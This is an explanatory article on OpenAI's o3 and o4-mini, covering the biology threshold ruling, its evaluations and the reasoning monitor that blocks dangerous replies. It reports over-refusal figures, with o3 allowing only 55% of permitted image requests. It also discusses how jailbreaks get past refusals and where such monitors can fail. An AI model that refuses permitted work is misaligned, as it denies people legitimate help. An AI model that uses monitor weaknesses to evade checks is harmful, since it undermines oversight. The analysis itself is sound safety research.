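# The biological and chemical safety monitor OpenAI deployed with o3 and o4-mini below its High threshold

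## o3, o4-mini and OpenAI's High threshold

o3 and o4-mini are two AI models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 16 April 2025. They shipped with a new safeguard: a separate AI model that checks conversations for biological and chemical danger and can block the answer. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the release, OpenAI (2025) also reported that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders, had found both models below the "High" threshold in every category of dangerous capability that the company tracks. High is the level at which OpenAI's own policy requires safeguards against misuse before release. So OpenAI put a biological and chemical safeguard around two models that, by its own ruling, did not have to have one. How odd that is depends on what High means and on how OpenAI decides that a model has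 reached it.

o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, language models that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. o3 was more powerful, while o4-mini was smaller and cheaper. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), described them as its first reasoning models that could use and combine every tool in ChatGPT. They could search the web, run Python code, analyse files and images, and generate images, and they were trained to decide when to use a tool as well as how. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team plans got both models on the first day, and free users could try o4-mini. An early version of o3 had already powered deep research, OpenAI's web-research agent, in February 2025, according to the company's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT.

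The original system card and its landing page (OpenAI, 2025) are both dated 16 April 2025. A later web copy is marked "Published March 1, 2024", so a citation based on it would read OpenAI (2024). That date cannot be right, because the card's introduction places the release under a policy that OpenAI finished in April 2025. The web copy also includes a section that OpenAI added in April 2026, so the biology results are in section 5.2 of the copy and section 4.2 of the original.

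### What High means in biology and chemistry

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs. The company published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. It released o3 and o4-mini the next day, and their system card was the first under the new rules. Version 2 is still essentially the basis of the company's approach. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. That August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company applied the framework's top threshold to an upcoming model.

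The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's other safety work covers lesser harms. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

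Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one at Critical opens a new kind of route without ready precedent. OpenAI defines High in biology and chemistry as the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

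In this definition, a "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The 2023 version gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example. A model could therefore greatly help professional virologists and still be below High. "Known" excludes newly invented agents, which belong under Critical. "Counterfactual" means that the help is measured by how much more the novice could do with the model than without it.

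"Without it" means with what was available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the comparison is with search engines, textbooks and papers, not with the chatbots available when OpenAI runs its tests. This makes the threshold stricter than one with a moving baseline. If each model were compared with the best rival model of the day, each release would add only a little to the one before, and a developer could make large gains over several releases without any single model providing "meaningful" extra help. Measured against 2021, those gains add up. If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, a separate clause says OpenAI may, under certain conditions, relax the safeguards it requires, but the threshold stays the same.

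However, the definition does not specify how much help is "meaningful" or what fraction of novices would have to succeed. OpenAI has to use its judgment to decide whether a set of test scores meets the definition.

A model would be Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It would also be Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. If a model reaches Critical in this category, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Nobody at OpenAI suggested that o3 was close to Critical.

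OpenAI's "Biological and Chemical" category names both fields, but OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A finding that o3 is below High in this category is therefore, in practice, a finding about its biological capability.

### From test results to a ruling

Before deployment, OpenAI runs what it calls scalable evaluations on every model the framework covers. These are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous capability. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report and submit it to SAG.

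SAG can then determine that the model has crossed the threshold, determine that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean probing by human experts, outside evaluations or laboratory studies. OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence, including the scores and how sound the tests are.

OpenAI runs its capability tests on both the release versions of its models and "helpful-only" models, which are internal versions trained to respond even when the answer is unsafe. Release versions often refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. On one set of written questions about biological threats, OpenAI reported that the release versions of o3 and o4-mini consistently refused everything that involved operational planning. The company treats even the helpful-only results as a lower bound, because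 better prompting, further training or additional software around the model might reveal more capability.

For a model below High, the procedure can end with SAG's determination. For a model at High, OpenAI also writes a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the safeguards that address each possibility, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. SAG reviews this report alongside the first one and can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Zach Stein-Perlman, an outside commentator who found the new framework better structured than the old one, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The objection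 seems fair as far as the wording goes, since "sufficiently" is about as open to interpretation as "meaningful".

SAG makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) makes the final decision to deploy, including any decision to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can decide without SAG's participation, and it appoints SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A committee of the company's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The ruling on o3 and o4-mini may be right, but it is an internal one, made by people whom management chose, under definitions that leave them a good deal of room for judgment.

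SAG reviewed the results for o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither model reached High in any of the three categories. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the models therefore "did not trigger a Safeguards Report", but that it had still deployed significant mitigations. The new monitor is one of them.

### The end of Low and Medium

OpenAI's verdicts on earlier models took a different form. Version 1 of the framework had four levels, and OpenAI assigned each model one of them in each category. Version 2 kept only the upper two. The table compares the definitions. Version 1 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together, whereas version 2 treats radiological and nuclear threats separately.

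| Level | Version 1, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model is about as useful as textbooks and search engines | No such level |
| Medium | The model meaningfully improves existing experts' ability to create a known threat | No such level |
| High | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat | The model gives novices meaningful help, relative to 2021 tools, that enables them to create known threats |
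| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone at all to create a known one, or can complete the full production cycle without human intervention | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the full production cycle without human intervention |

OpenAI was still using the old system eleven weeks before it released o3. On 31 January 2025 it released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, which it rated Medium for CBRN, Low for cybersecurity, Medium for persuasion and Medium for autonomy in the scorecard at the top of the web page for the model's card. In the full card, OpenAI (2025) explained that o3-mini met the Medium threshold for CBRN because it could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. In April the company reported the same finding about o3 and o4-mini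 in almost the same words, but it gave no rating and said only that the two models were below High.

That phrase applies equally to a model no more useful than a library and to one that narrowly missed the threshold. The old labels at least distinguished the first kind of model from one that gives experts real help.

OpenAI explained its removal of the Low and Medium levels in version 2's list of changes, writing that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. The old deployment rule partly supports this explanation, since it allowed the release of only models scoring Medium or below and so treated Low and Medium models alike. But in the o3-mini card, OpenAI gave the Medium ratings as a reason for strengthening its mitigations, and it listed heightened monitoring for CBRN and persuasion risks "given their Medium risk levels". By the time OpenAI deployed the o3 monitor,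 it had removed the Medium label, so extra monitoring on a model below High was no longer tied to a named level.

Version 2 also changed what the rating measures. Version 1 gave each model one score before safeguards and another after, and the deployment rule applied to the second. In principle, OpenAI could have trained a High model to refuse, run the same tests again and rated it Medium. In version 2 the company calls retesting the safeguarded model's capabilities a flawed approach and abandons it. High now describes what someone could get from the model without its refusals, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately. SAG's finding that o3 and o4-mini were below High is therefore about the models themselves, and would have been the same if OpenAI had released them without the new monitor.

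### A model that refuses and a system that blocks

OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to refuse dangerous requests and used a separate model to monitor conversations. In the launch post, OpenAI described rebuilding its safety training data with new examples of requests to refuse in areas such as biological threats. It also trained a reasoning monitor, a second language model that works from safety rules written by people and judges the conversation without changing o3 itself.

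When a user asks for something dangerous in biology, the model normally refuses, and the monitor has nothing harmful to block. But people do find ways to phrase requests that get past a model's training, known as jailbreaks, and if refusal were the only safeguard, the user would then have the answer. A monitor adds a second check that can block the response before it reaches the user. OpenAI's framework lists the two safeguards under separate headings. "Robustness" is the claim that users cannot get harmful help from the model, and "usage monitoring" is the claim that, if they can, the company will stop or catch them in time.

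The models' own refusals and the monitor both involve a model reasoning about rules. OpenAI trains its o-series models to reason about its safety policies before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment. The monitor is a separate model with a different function, and a prompt that stops o3 from refusing will not necessarily get past it.

The models' refusals and the monitor can fail separately, so OpenAI has to test them separately. Both tests rely on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce unsafe output. To test refusals, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini against collections of known jailbreaks, including some written by human red-teamers, and counted how often the output stayed safe. To test the monitor, it took conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe in a campaign on biological risk and checked how many the monitor would have blocked. The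 98.7% reported in the system card comes from this second test, so it measures the monitor's performance rather than how often o3 refuses.

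## Why OpenAI placed the models below High in biology

OpenAI's published evidence for its biology ruling comes from four sets of written questions. OpenAI tested several versions of o3 and o4-mini on them, including the helpful-only versions and the "launch candidates" it intended to release, and compared most of the scores with those of human experts. The High threshold concerns how much a model helps novices, but no novices used the models in these tests, so OpenAI had to infer that help from how well the models answered questions on their own.

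| Test | Format | Human score | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Long written answers | None given | Helpful-only models above 20% in all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions | 40% (average) | All above 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions | 54% (expert consensus), 42% (median expert) | All below 54%, and all but one version below 42% |
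| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80% (expert consensus), 63% (80th-percentile expert) | None above 80%, all above 63% |

### Four tests with mixed results

The long-form questions match the threshold's subject most closely. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, and they cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. OpenAI concluded that the helpful-only models seemed able to pull together relevant information at all five stages. It also said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that the questions would soon be too easy to show which models were stronger. But a score above 20% is hard to interpret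 without a human score for comparison.

The virology questions, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, test whether a model can work out from text and images what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. Every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score, including the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o was not rated High, so beating that average cannot be enough for the rating. OpenAI must either require a higher score on this test or give the test little weight, and it did not say which.

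ProtocolQA is a published set of questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question introduces a serious error into a common laboratory protocol, describes the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options to make the test harder and more realistic, and had 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience take it for comparison. The models did worst against the experts on this test. Only one version, the helpful-only o3 with web browsing, beat the median expert.

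That exception is important because High concerns what someone could get from a model without its refusals, and the released o3 could browse the web. Scores on the same test also rose quickly. In February 2025, OpenAI reported a best score of 28%, from deep research, which ran on an early version of o3. Less than two months later, the helpful-only o3 scored at least 14 points higher. Some of the gain might be spurious, since people discuss the original questions online and a model may have picked up hints.

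The test also has only 108 questions, so a score near 42% could shift by up to about nine points either way depending on which questions were included (a rough 95% margin). The two expert baselines are only 12 points apart. OpenAI's confidence intervals reflect only how much a model's answers vary between attempts at the same questions, and OpenAI acknowledges that these intervals can be too narrow for small tests.

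For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote questions meant to be obscure to anyone who had not worked in the field or tried the protocol. They never published the questions, so the models could not have found the answers online. Every version of o3 and o4-mini beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert, but none beat the experts' consensus. OpenAI doesn't define "consensus", but it presumably means the answers the experts settled on as a group.

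*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes one common way to use expert scores, which is to treat a model that scores below human experts as too weak to be a concern. By that standard, the virology test does not rule out concern for any version of the models. ProtocolQA rules it out for most versions, but for the helpful-only o3 with browsing, the result depends on whether the model is compared with the median expert or the expert consensus. The tacit-knowledge result depends on the same choice. A novice would presumably gain a lot from one competent adviser without needing a panel, which is a reason to prefer the lower baselines. The strongest version of o3 scored above all of those lower baselines.

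### "On the cusp"

o3 and o4-mini could help experts with planning, which OpenAI considered a limited risk because such experts already know a great deal. But it thought the ability might be an early sign of what later models could do. It also warned that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known threats, an ability that would make them High. It expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future" and was increasing its investment in safeguards and harder tests. It urged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of materials that could contribute to such threats.

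OpenAI had first published this warning, in almost the same words, in the deep research system card of 25 February. OpenAI's models had since improved a good deal on ProtocolQA, but the company's description of how close they were to High had not changed. On 15 April, the day before the release, OpenAI wrote in its new framework that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology.

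The February card also reports two assessments by outside experts, which OpenAI did not repeat for o3. Biosecurity specialists from the firm Signature Science tried to get ideas for novel threats from a version of deep research without its full safety training, and none of their 31 scenarios reached a High or Critical level. A second group reviewed the test results, used the model a little, and judged that it would not "fully" enable the average novice to create a biological threat.

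That last opinion is the most direct evidence about novices in either system card, and it supports placing the models below High. However, the experts judged an early version of o3, before the jump in ProtocolQA scores. "Fully enabled" is also a stricter standard than the framework's "meaningful" assistance, since a novice could get a lot of help from a model and still be some way from succeeding.

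### No published score for High

OpenAI's warning that its models were on the cusp of High is consistent with its decision that they were below it. But placing a model just below a threshold requires knowing fairly precisely where the threshold is, and OpenAI's text doesn't give a score on any of the four tests, or a combination of scores, that would have made o3 High.

OpenAI does set such scores internally, and in the deep research card it calls them "indicators". It reported there that deep research met the cybersecurity indicator for Medium but not the one for High. It said nothing equivalent about biology in either card, so outsiders cannot tell how close o3 came to High.

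Stein-Perlman (2025) makes this objection in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, arguing that OpenAI does not explain how it reached its conclusion about biology, how it thinks test scores translate into help for people, or what results would change its mind. Stein-Perlman also reads the scores as a sign that o3 does have dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI's models match or substantially beat the expert baseline on every test that has one. That is too strong, because the comparison holds for the average, median and 80th-percentile baselines but not for the consensus ones. The post's weaker claim about dangerous capabilities, that the results "certainly don't seem to rule it out", is justified.

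Reed and colleagues, two of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, reached a similar conclusion more systematically. They compared OpenAI's report on o3 with reports on models from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using a checklist of what outside reviewers need to know about biological and chemical tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for the long-form questions. None of the three companies said concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion about its model.

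One defence of OpenAI's silence here is that SAG makes a holistic judgment, and that a fixed pass mark might suggest false precision when nobody yet knows how to translate the test results into real-world risk. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to avoid binding cut-offs. They ask only that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest more risk than expected. The company would remain free to revise its interpretation later. OpenAI could have done this with the indicators it already had.

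### Why OpenAI calls the scores a lower bound

OpenAI treats its scores as a minimum because other ways of testing might bring out more capability. The scores are therefore better evidence that a model has reached High than that it has not, since a wrong answer may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find the right way to draw it out. Web browsing alone raised the o3 launch candidate's score on the tacit-knowledge test by seven percentage points. Because OpenAI used these scores to support a finding that the models were below High, any shortfall in the testing would have made that finding look better supported than it was.

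A test can also err in the other direction by overstating how much a novice would gain. Experts write the questions, each question is self-contained, and the model does not have to explain anything to a confused beginner or handle equipment. The two errors may not cancel out, and OpenAI did not estimate the size of either.

### A harder version of the virology test

Later in April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, which PhD-level virologists wrote and checked so that the answers would be hard to find with a web search. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, o3 got 43.8% right, the highest score of any model, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Each expert answered questions in their own specialities, and o3 outscored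 94% of them on those same questions.

OpenAI's 350 virology questions were an early variant of this test, with a different answer format. OpenAI's format asks the model to pick one correct answer, whereas SecureBio recommends asking for every correct answer, which is much harder. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in OpenAI's version. In SecureBio's version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so OpenAI's version was probably too easy to register the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended format only after o3's release, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it, but SAG was working from a test that showed no improvement in virology from o1 to o3.

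The Center for AI Safety argues that expert-level help with such methods is "highly dual-use", meaning that it could do a lot of harm as well as good, and that companies should keep it out of publicly available systems. A rule about expert-level troubleshooting would have required safeguards for o3, but OpenAI's rule is about enabling novices, and a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test doesn't show that a model can do this. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a more recent AI model, describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

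OpenAI gave the US AI Safety Institute early access to o3 and o4-mini to test their biological capabilities, and gave the UK AI Security Institute access to test their biological and chemical capabilities. The system card includes no results from either institute. It summarizes work by three other outside groups, but that work covers autonomy, deception and cybersecurity, so the card has no outside biology results to compare with OpenAI's own.

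### What happened when novices used the models

Sceptics of biological risk from AI and people who build tests for it agree on what better evidence would look like. The sceptical paper *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more rigorous assessments that are realistic and properly controlled. SecureBio, which supplied OpenAI's virology questions, accepts in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that the strongest evidence would come from "uplift studies", which measure whether people do better at a biological task when they have AI. It maintains that question-based tests, though weaker evidence, are still important.

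*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), an uplift study done entirely on a computer, compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a range of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the scores were 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without. So novices can get useful answers from language models, even to questions that specialists wrote, which weakens the idea that only an expert would know what to ask.

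*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of laboratory work with 153 participants at the research organisation Active Site. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Between June and August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working without human guidance on five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose safe materials for all the tasks.

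Half of the participants could use the internet and language models, and the other half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. This is close to the comparison in OpenAI's definition of High, which is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021.

Participants with AI access could use o3, o4-mini and other leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all without the companies' safety classifiers. About 42% of the text they generated came from OpenAI's models, including some from GPT-5, which became available on 7 August. Hong and colleagues compared people with and without AI but did not compare the models, so their results can't isolate the effect of o3.

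The study's main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants who could use language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference just missed statistical significance overall but reached it among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

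The participants' chat logs help explain the gap between this result and the question scores. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices were less likely than specialists to notice these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty is in seeing how to do the physical work.

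The trial could have missed a real benefit to novices from o3 because it had little statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but very few people in either group finished. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to one. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they made the work easier than it would be in reality by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the process into separate tasks.

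### How well the ruling holds up

The trial is the best evidence available on whether o3 belonged below High, and it mostly supports OpenAI. If mid-2025 models had given novices the kind of help OpenAI's threshold describes, more than 4 of 77 people would probably have completed three simplified tasks in eight weeks. The trial also shows why o3's lead over virologists on written questions is weak evidence of how much it helps novices.

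However, the trial measured the average effect on ordinary volunteers. A threshold for severe harm also has to allow for an unusually persistent person who is good at using AI, and a trial of 77 participants provides little evidence about such people. If they would have gained substantially more from o3 than the volunteers did, the ruling could be wrong even though the trial's average is accurate.

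Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, ten months after the release, so OpenAI could not have relied on them. The evidence it had published by April 2025 consisted of scores above some expert baselines and below others, and an opinion from outside experts about an earlier version of the model. The decision to place the models below High was probably correct, but nobody outside the company could have confirmed that from the system card. They also could not have shown that it was wrong, because OpenAI had not stated what would count against it.

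## How the monitor blocks a response, and what stands around it

The system card describes the new monitor's design in only two sentences, calling it "a safety-focused reasoning monitor similar to that used in GPT-4o Image Generation" that can block responses. OpenAI's launch post adds that the monitor worked from written safety specifications that people could interpret.

Further detail is scattered across five other OpenAI documents: two from March 2025 on image generation, one from June on biology, and two from October on a later safety tool. Only the June document mentions o3.

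### One request, step by step

A user might ask o3 why a virus culture keeps failing and exactly how to fix it. A student could have a good reason to ask, but the answer could also help someone who wants to make a weapon.

The first safeguard is o3's own training in deliberative alignment. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the model picks out the relevant policy text in its chain of thought and drafts a safer response. So o3 might refuse or explain in general terms why cultures fail.

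OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a post from 18 June, describes its default for dual-use requests like this one from the general public. Models give high-level information that supports expert understanding but withhold the detail a novice would need. OpenAI singles out step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting as risky if misused.

If o3 writes the full instructions anyway, the monitor should catch them by checking the conversation against its written policy. OpenAI's descriptions differ on what the monitor checks. The launch post mentions flagging dangerous prompts and the card describes blocking responses, but the test reported in both used whole conversations. The monitor probably checked the question and answer together, because an answer like "lower the temperature by two degrees" is dangerous only as a reply to certain questions.

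When the monitor finds a violation, the system can withhold the response. OpenAI's card mentions "blocking logic", which suggests a rule for when the monitor's verdict leads to a block, such as a minimum level of confidence, but the card doesn't describe one.

OpenAI also did not publish what an o3 user would see at that point. In a post on its user forum, *`Terms of use` and `Usage policies` for scientific protocols*, online by October 2025, someone who had asked for a DNA-sequencing protocol reported getting a notice that began "We've limited access to this content for safety reasons." It is unclear from the post which model or safeguard produced the notice. On a 2026 help page, OpenAI asks people whose harmless requests it repeatedly blocks to send its support staff the exact message, the time and the request ID.

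A block also starts a review. Under the process OpenAI described in June, automated systems examine the case first, and people look at it when needed. The company can then suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

OpenAI wrote in June that it had rolled out "initial versions" of this plan on many current models, including o3. It is less clear how much of the plan existed on 16 April, because the April card mentions human monitoring and enforcement against accounts but no automated review between the block and the human reviewer. OpenAI also said that its deployments had helped it "work out the kinks in our human review workflows", so the process around o3 was evidently still changing after the release.

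### The image-generation monitor

OpenAI had introduced the earlier monitor on 25 March 2025, three weeks before o3, when it added image generation to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three points at which the system could stop a forbidden image. First, the chat model could refuse to start the process. If it didn't refuse, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) checked the prompt and could stop the image tool from running. After the tool made an image, further checks could withhold it, including classifiers for child sexual abuse material and the reasoning monitor, which OpenAI described as a multimodal model "custom-trained to reason about content policies".

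The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), describes the reasoning model in almost the same words that OpenAI later used for the biology monitor. During development, OpenAI also used the model to find and fix ambiguities in its policies. This is an advantage of a monitor that works from text, because an ambiguous rule tends to produce inconsistent verdicts, and staff can read the model's reasoning to find the wording responsible.

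The addendum also gives figures for how the blocking systems and the chat model's refusals worked together. OpenAI measured how often the system avoided unsafe output and how often it allowed requests that OpenAI's policies permit. OpenAI never published such figures for o3 in biology.

| Test prompts | Safeguards | Avoided unsafe output | Allowed permitted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| From outside red-teamers | Blocking only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
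| From outside red-teamers | Blocking and refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Modelled on real use | Blocking only | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Modelled on real use | Blocking and refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

On the red-teamers' prompts, adding refusals removed about a third of the unsafe output that the blocking systems had let through, but it more than doubled the share of permitted requests that the system turned down. Refusals were therefore less precise than the blocking systems. On prompts modelled on real use, adding refusals made hardly any difference to the amount of unsafe output or the share of permitted requests turned down.

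OpenAI reused these image safeguards for o3 and o4-mini, which can call the image tool, with similar results. On a set of adversarial prompts, both models avoided unsafe output 98% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. But the system allowed only 55% of permitted requests with o3 and 64% with o4-mini, compared with 86% with GPT-4o. In the system card, OpenAI described the models as performing "at parity", which fits the safety scores but not the share of permitted requests allowed. The blocking systems were the same for all three models, so the extra refusals presumably came from o3 and o4-mini themselves.

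These results support giving some of the work to a separate monitor instead of training the main model to be more and more cautious. They don't show how well the monitor worked on its own, because OpenAI tested it together with the classifiers. They also concern images, where the policy covers things like violence and sexual content that most adults can recognise, whereas judging whether a laboratory instruction is dangerous takes specialist knowledge.

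The system can also check an image before anyone sees it, because the image is complete before it appears. But chatbots usually display text as they write it, so a text monitor must either hold back the answer until the check is finished or risk showing the user part of a dangerous answer before blocking it. OpenAI did not say which approach it chose for o3.

The image monitor now does more of the checking. OpenAI's September 2026 safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a monitor that checks all the text and images going into the tool as well as the final picture.

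### A written policy instead of labelled examples

To build most safety classifiers, by contrast, people write a policy, use it to label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and train a model on the labeled examples. The model isn't given the policy itself, so it has to learn the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common and then apply it to new text.

A policy-based monitor takes the policy as an input. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a more recent monitor of this type, defines the task formally. The monitor receives the content $x$ and a policy $P = \{r_1, \dots, r_n\}$, which is a list of rules. It outputs a verdict $y$ (safe or unsafe), the category or rule $c$ that the content triggered and, optionally, its reasoning $z$. An ordinary classifier computes $y = f(x)$, so the policy is only implicit in the trained function $f$. A policy-based monitor computes $(y, c, z)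 = g(x, P)$, so its operator can change $P$ without changing $g$.

If OpenAI decided to allow general explanations of how vaccine makers weaken viruses but not laboratory procedures for doing it, staff could update a policy-based monitor by editing a paragraph of its policy. To make the same change to an ordinary classifier, they would have to find or write examples of both kinds of explanation, label them and retrain the model.

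OpenAI's fullest account of this approach is *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, published on 29 October 2025 alongside two models that anyone could download and use to classify content under their own policy. OpenAI based the models on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained on policy-labelling tasks, using reinforcement learning to reward judgements that matched those of human experts. The method still needs people to label examples, but the model learns from them how to apply a policy, so it can also handle policies it was not trained on.

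OpenAI reports that reasoning works especially well when the harm is new or changing, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, there are too few examples to train a good one, or speed matters less than the quality of the label. Biological misuse seems to meet at least the first three conditions. Real attempts to get help with a weapon are rare, so a developer can't easily collect tens of thousands of varied examples.

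The main disadvantage of a reasoning monitor is that it has to generate a chain of thought before it gives a verdict, which takes time and computing power. A small classifier gives its verdict almost at once. In some launches in 2025, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total compute for safety reasoning. To limit the compute and delay, it uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines. It also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so that the user doesn't have to wait for the verdict but OpenAI can still intervene.

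OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform the reasoning model gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggested that developers facing more complex risks might prefer to train a classifier. This seems to conflict slightly with the advice to use reasoning for subtle subjects. The two recommendations are consistent if the choice depends on how many good examples developers have, with reasoning the better option until they have enough.

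The accompanying technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), describes a test in which each model had to apply several policies to the same content. Safety Reasoner got every policy right for 52.2% of the inputs, compared with 46.3% for the larger of the two public models and 43.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not trained specially for this work. The scores are low partly because a mistake on any one policy counts as a failure. For example, a monitor that was right 94% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 54% of the time. OpenAI did not report the number of policies or a separate figure for biology.

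Special training made much less difference on two older public tests of content moderation. On a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, Safety Reasoner scored 82.8% on one test and 81.3% on the other, while GPT-5's reasoning version scored 79.8% and 81.0%. The training seems to help most when a model has to apply several detailed policies at once.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a reasoning monitor can also produce an explanation that staff can check. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's chains of thought can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A reviewer may therefore learn from the monitor's reasoning why it blocked a response, but would still have to compare that reasoning with the actual policy.

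### How much of this applies to o3

Beyond the few facts in the card and the launch post, any account of the o3 monitor's design is inference.

The connection to Safety Reasoner is a fairly strong inference. OpenAI wrote in October that Safety Reasoner evaluates its image generator's output and blocks unsafe images in real time, as the reasoning monitor did in March. If the two are the same system or successive versions of it, then the o3 monitor, which OpenAI called similar to the March monitor, was probably an early relative of Safety Reasoner. But OpenAI names GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which both came after o3, as the systems that use Safety Reasoner in their layered safeguards.

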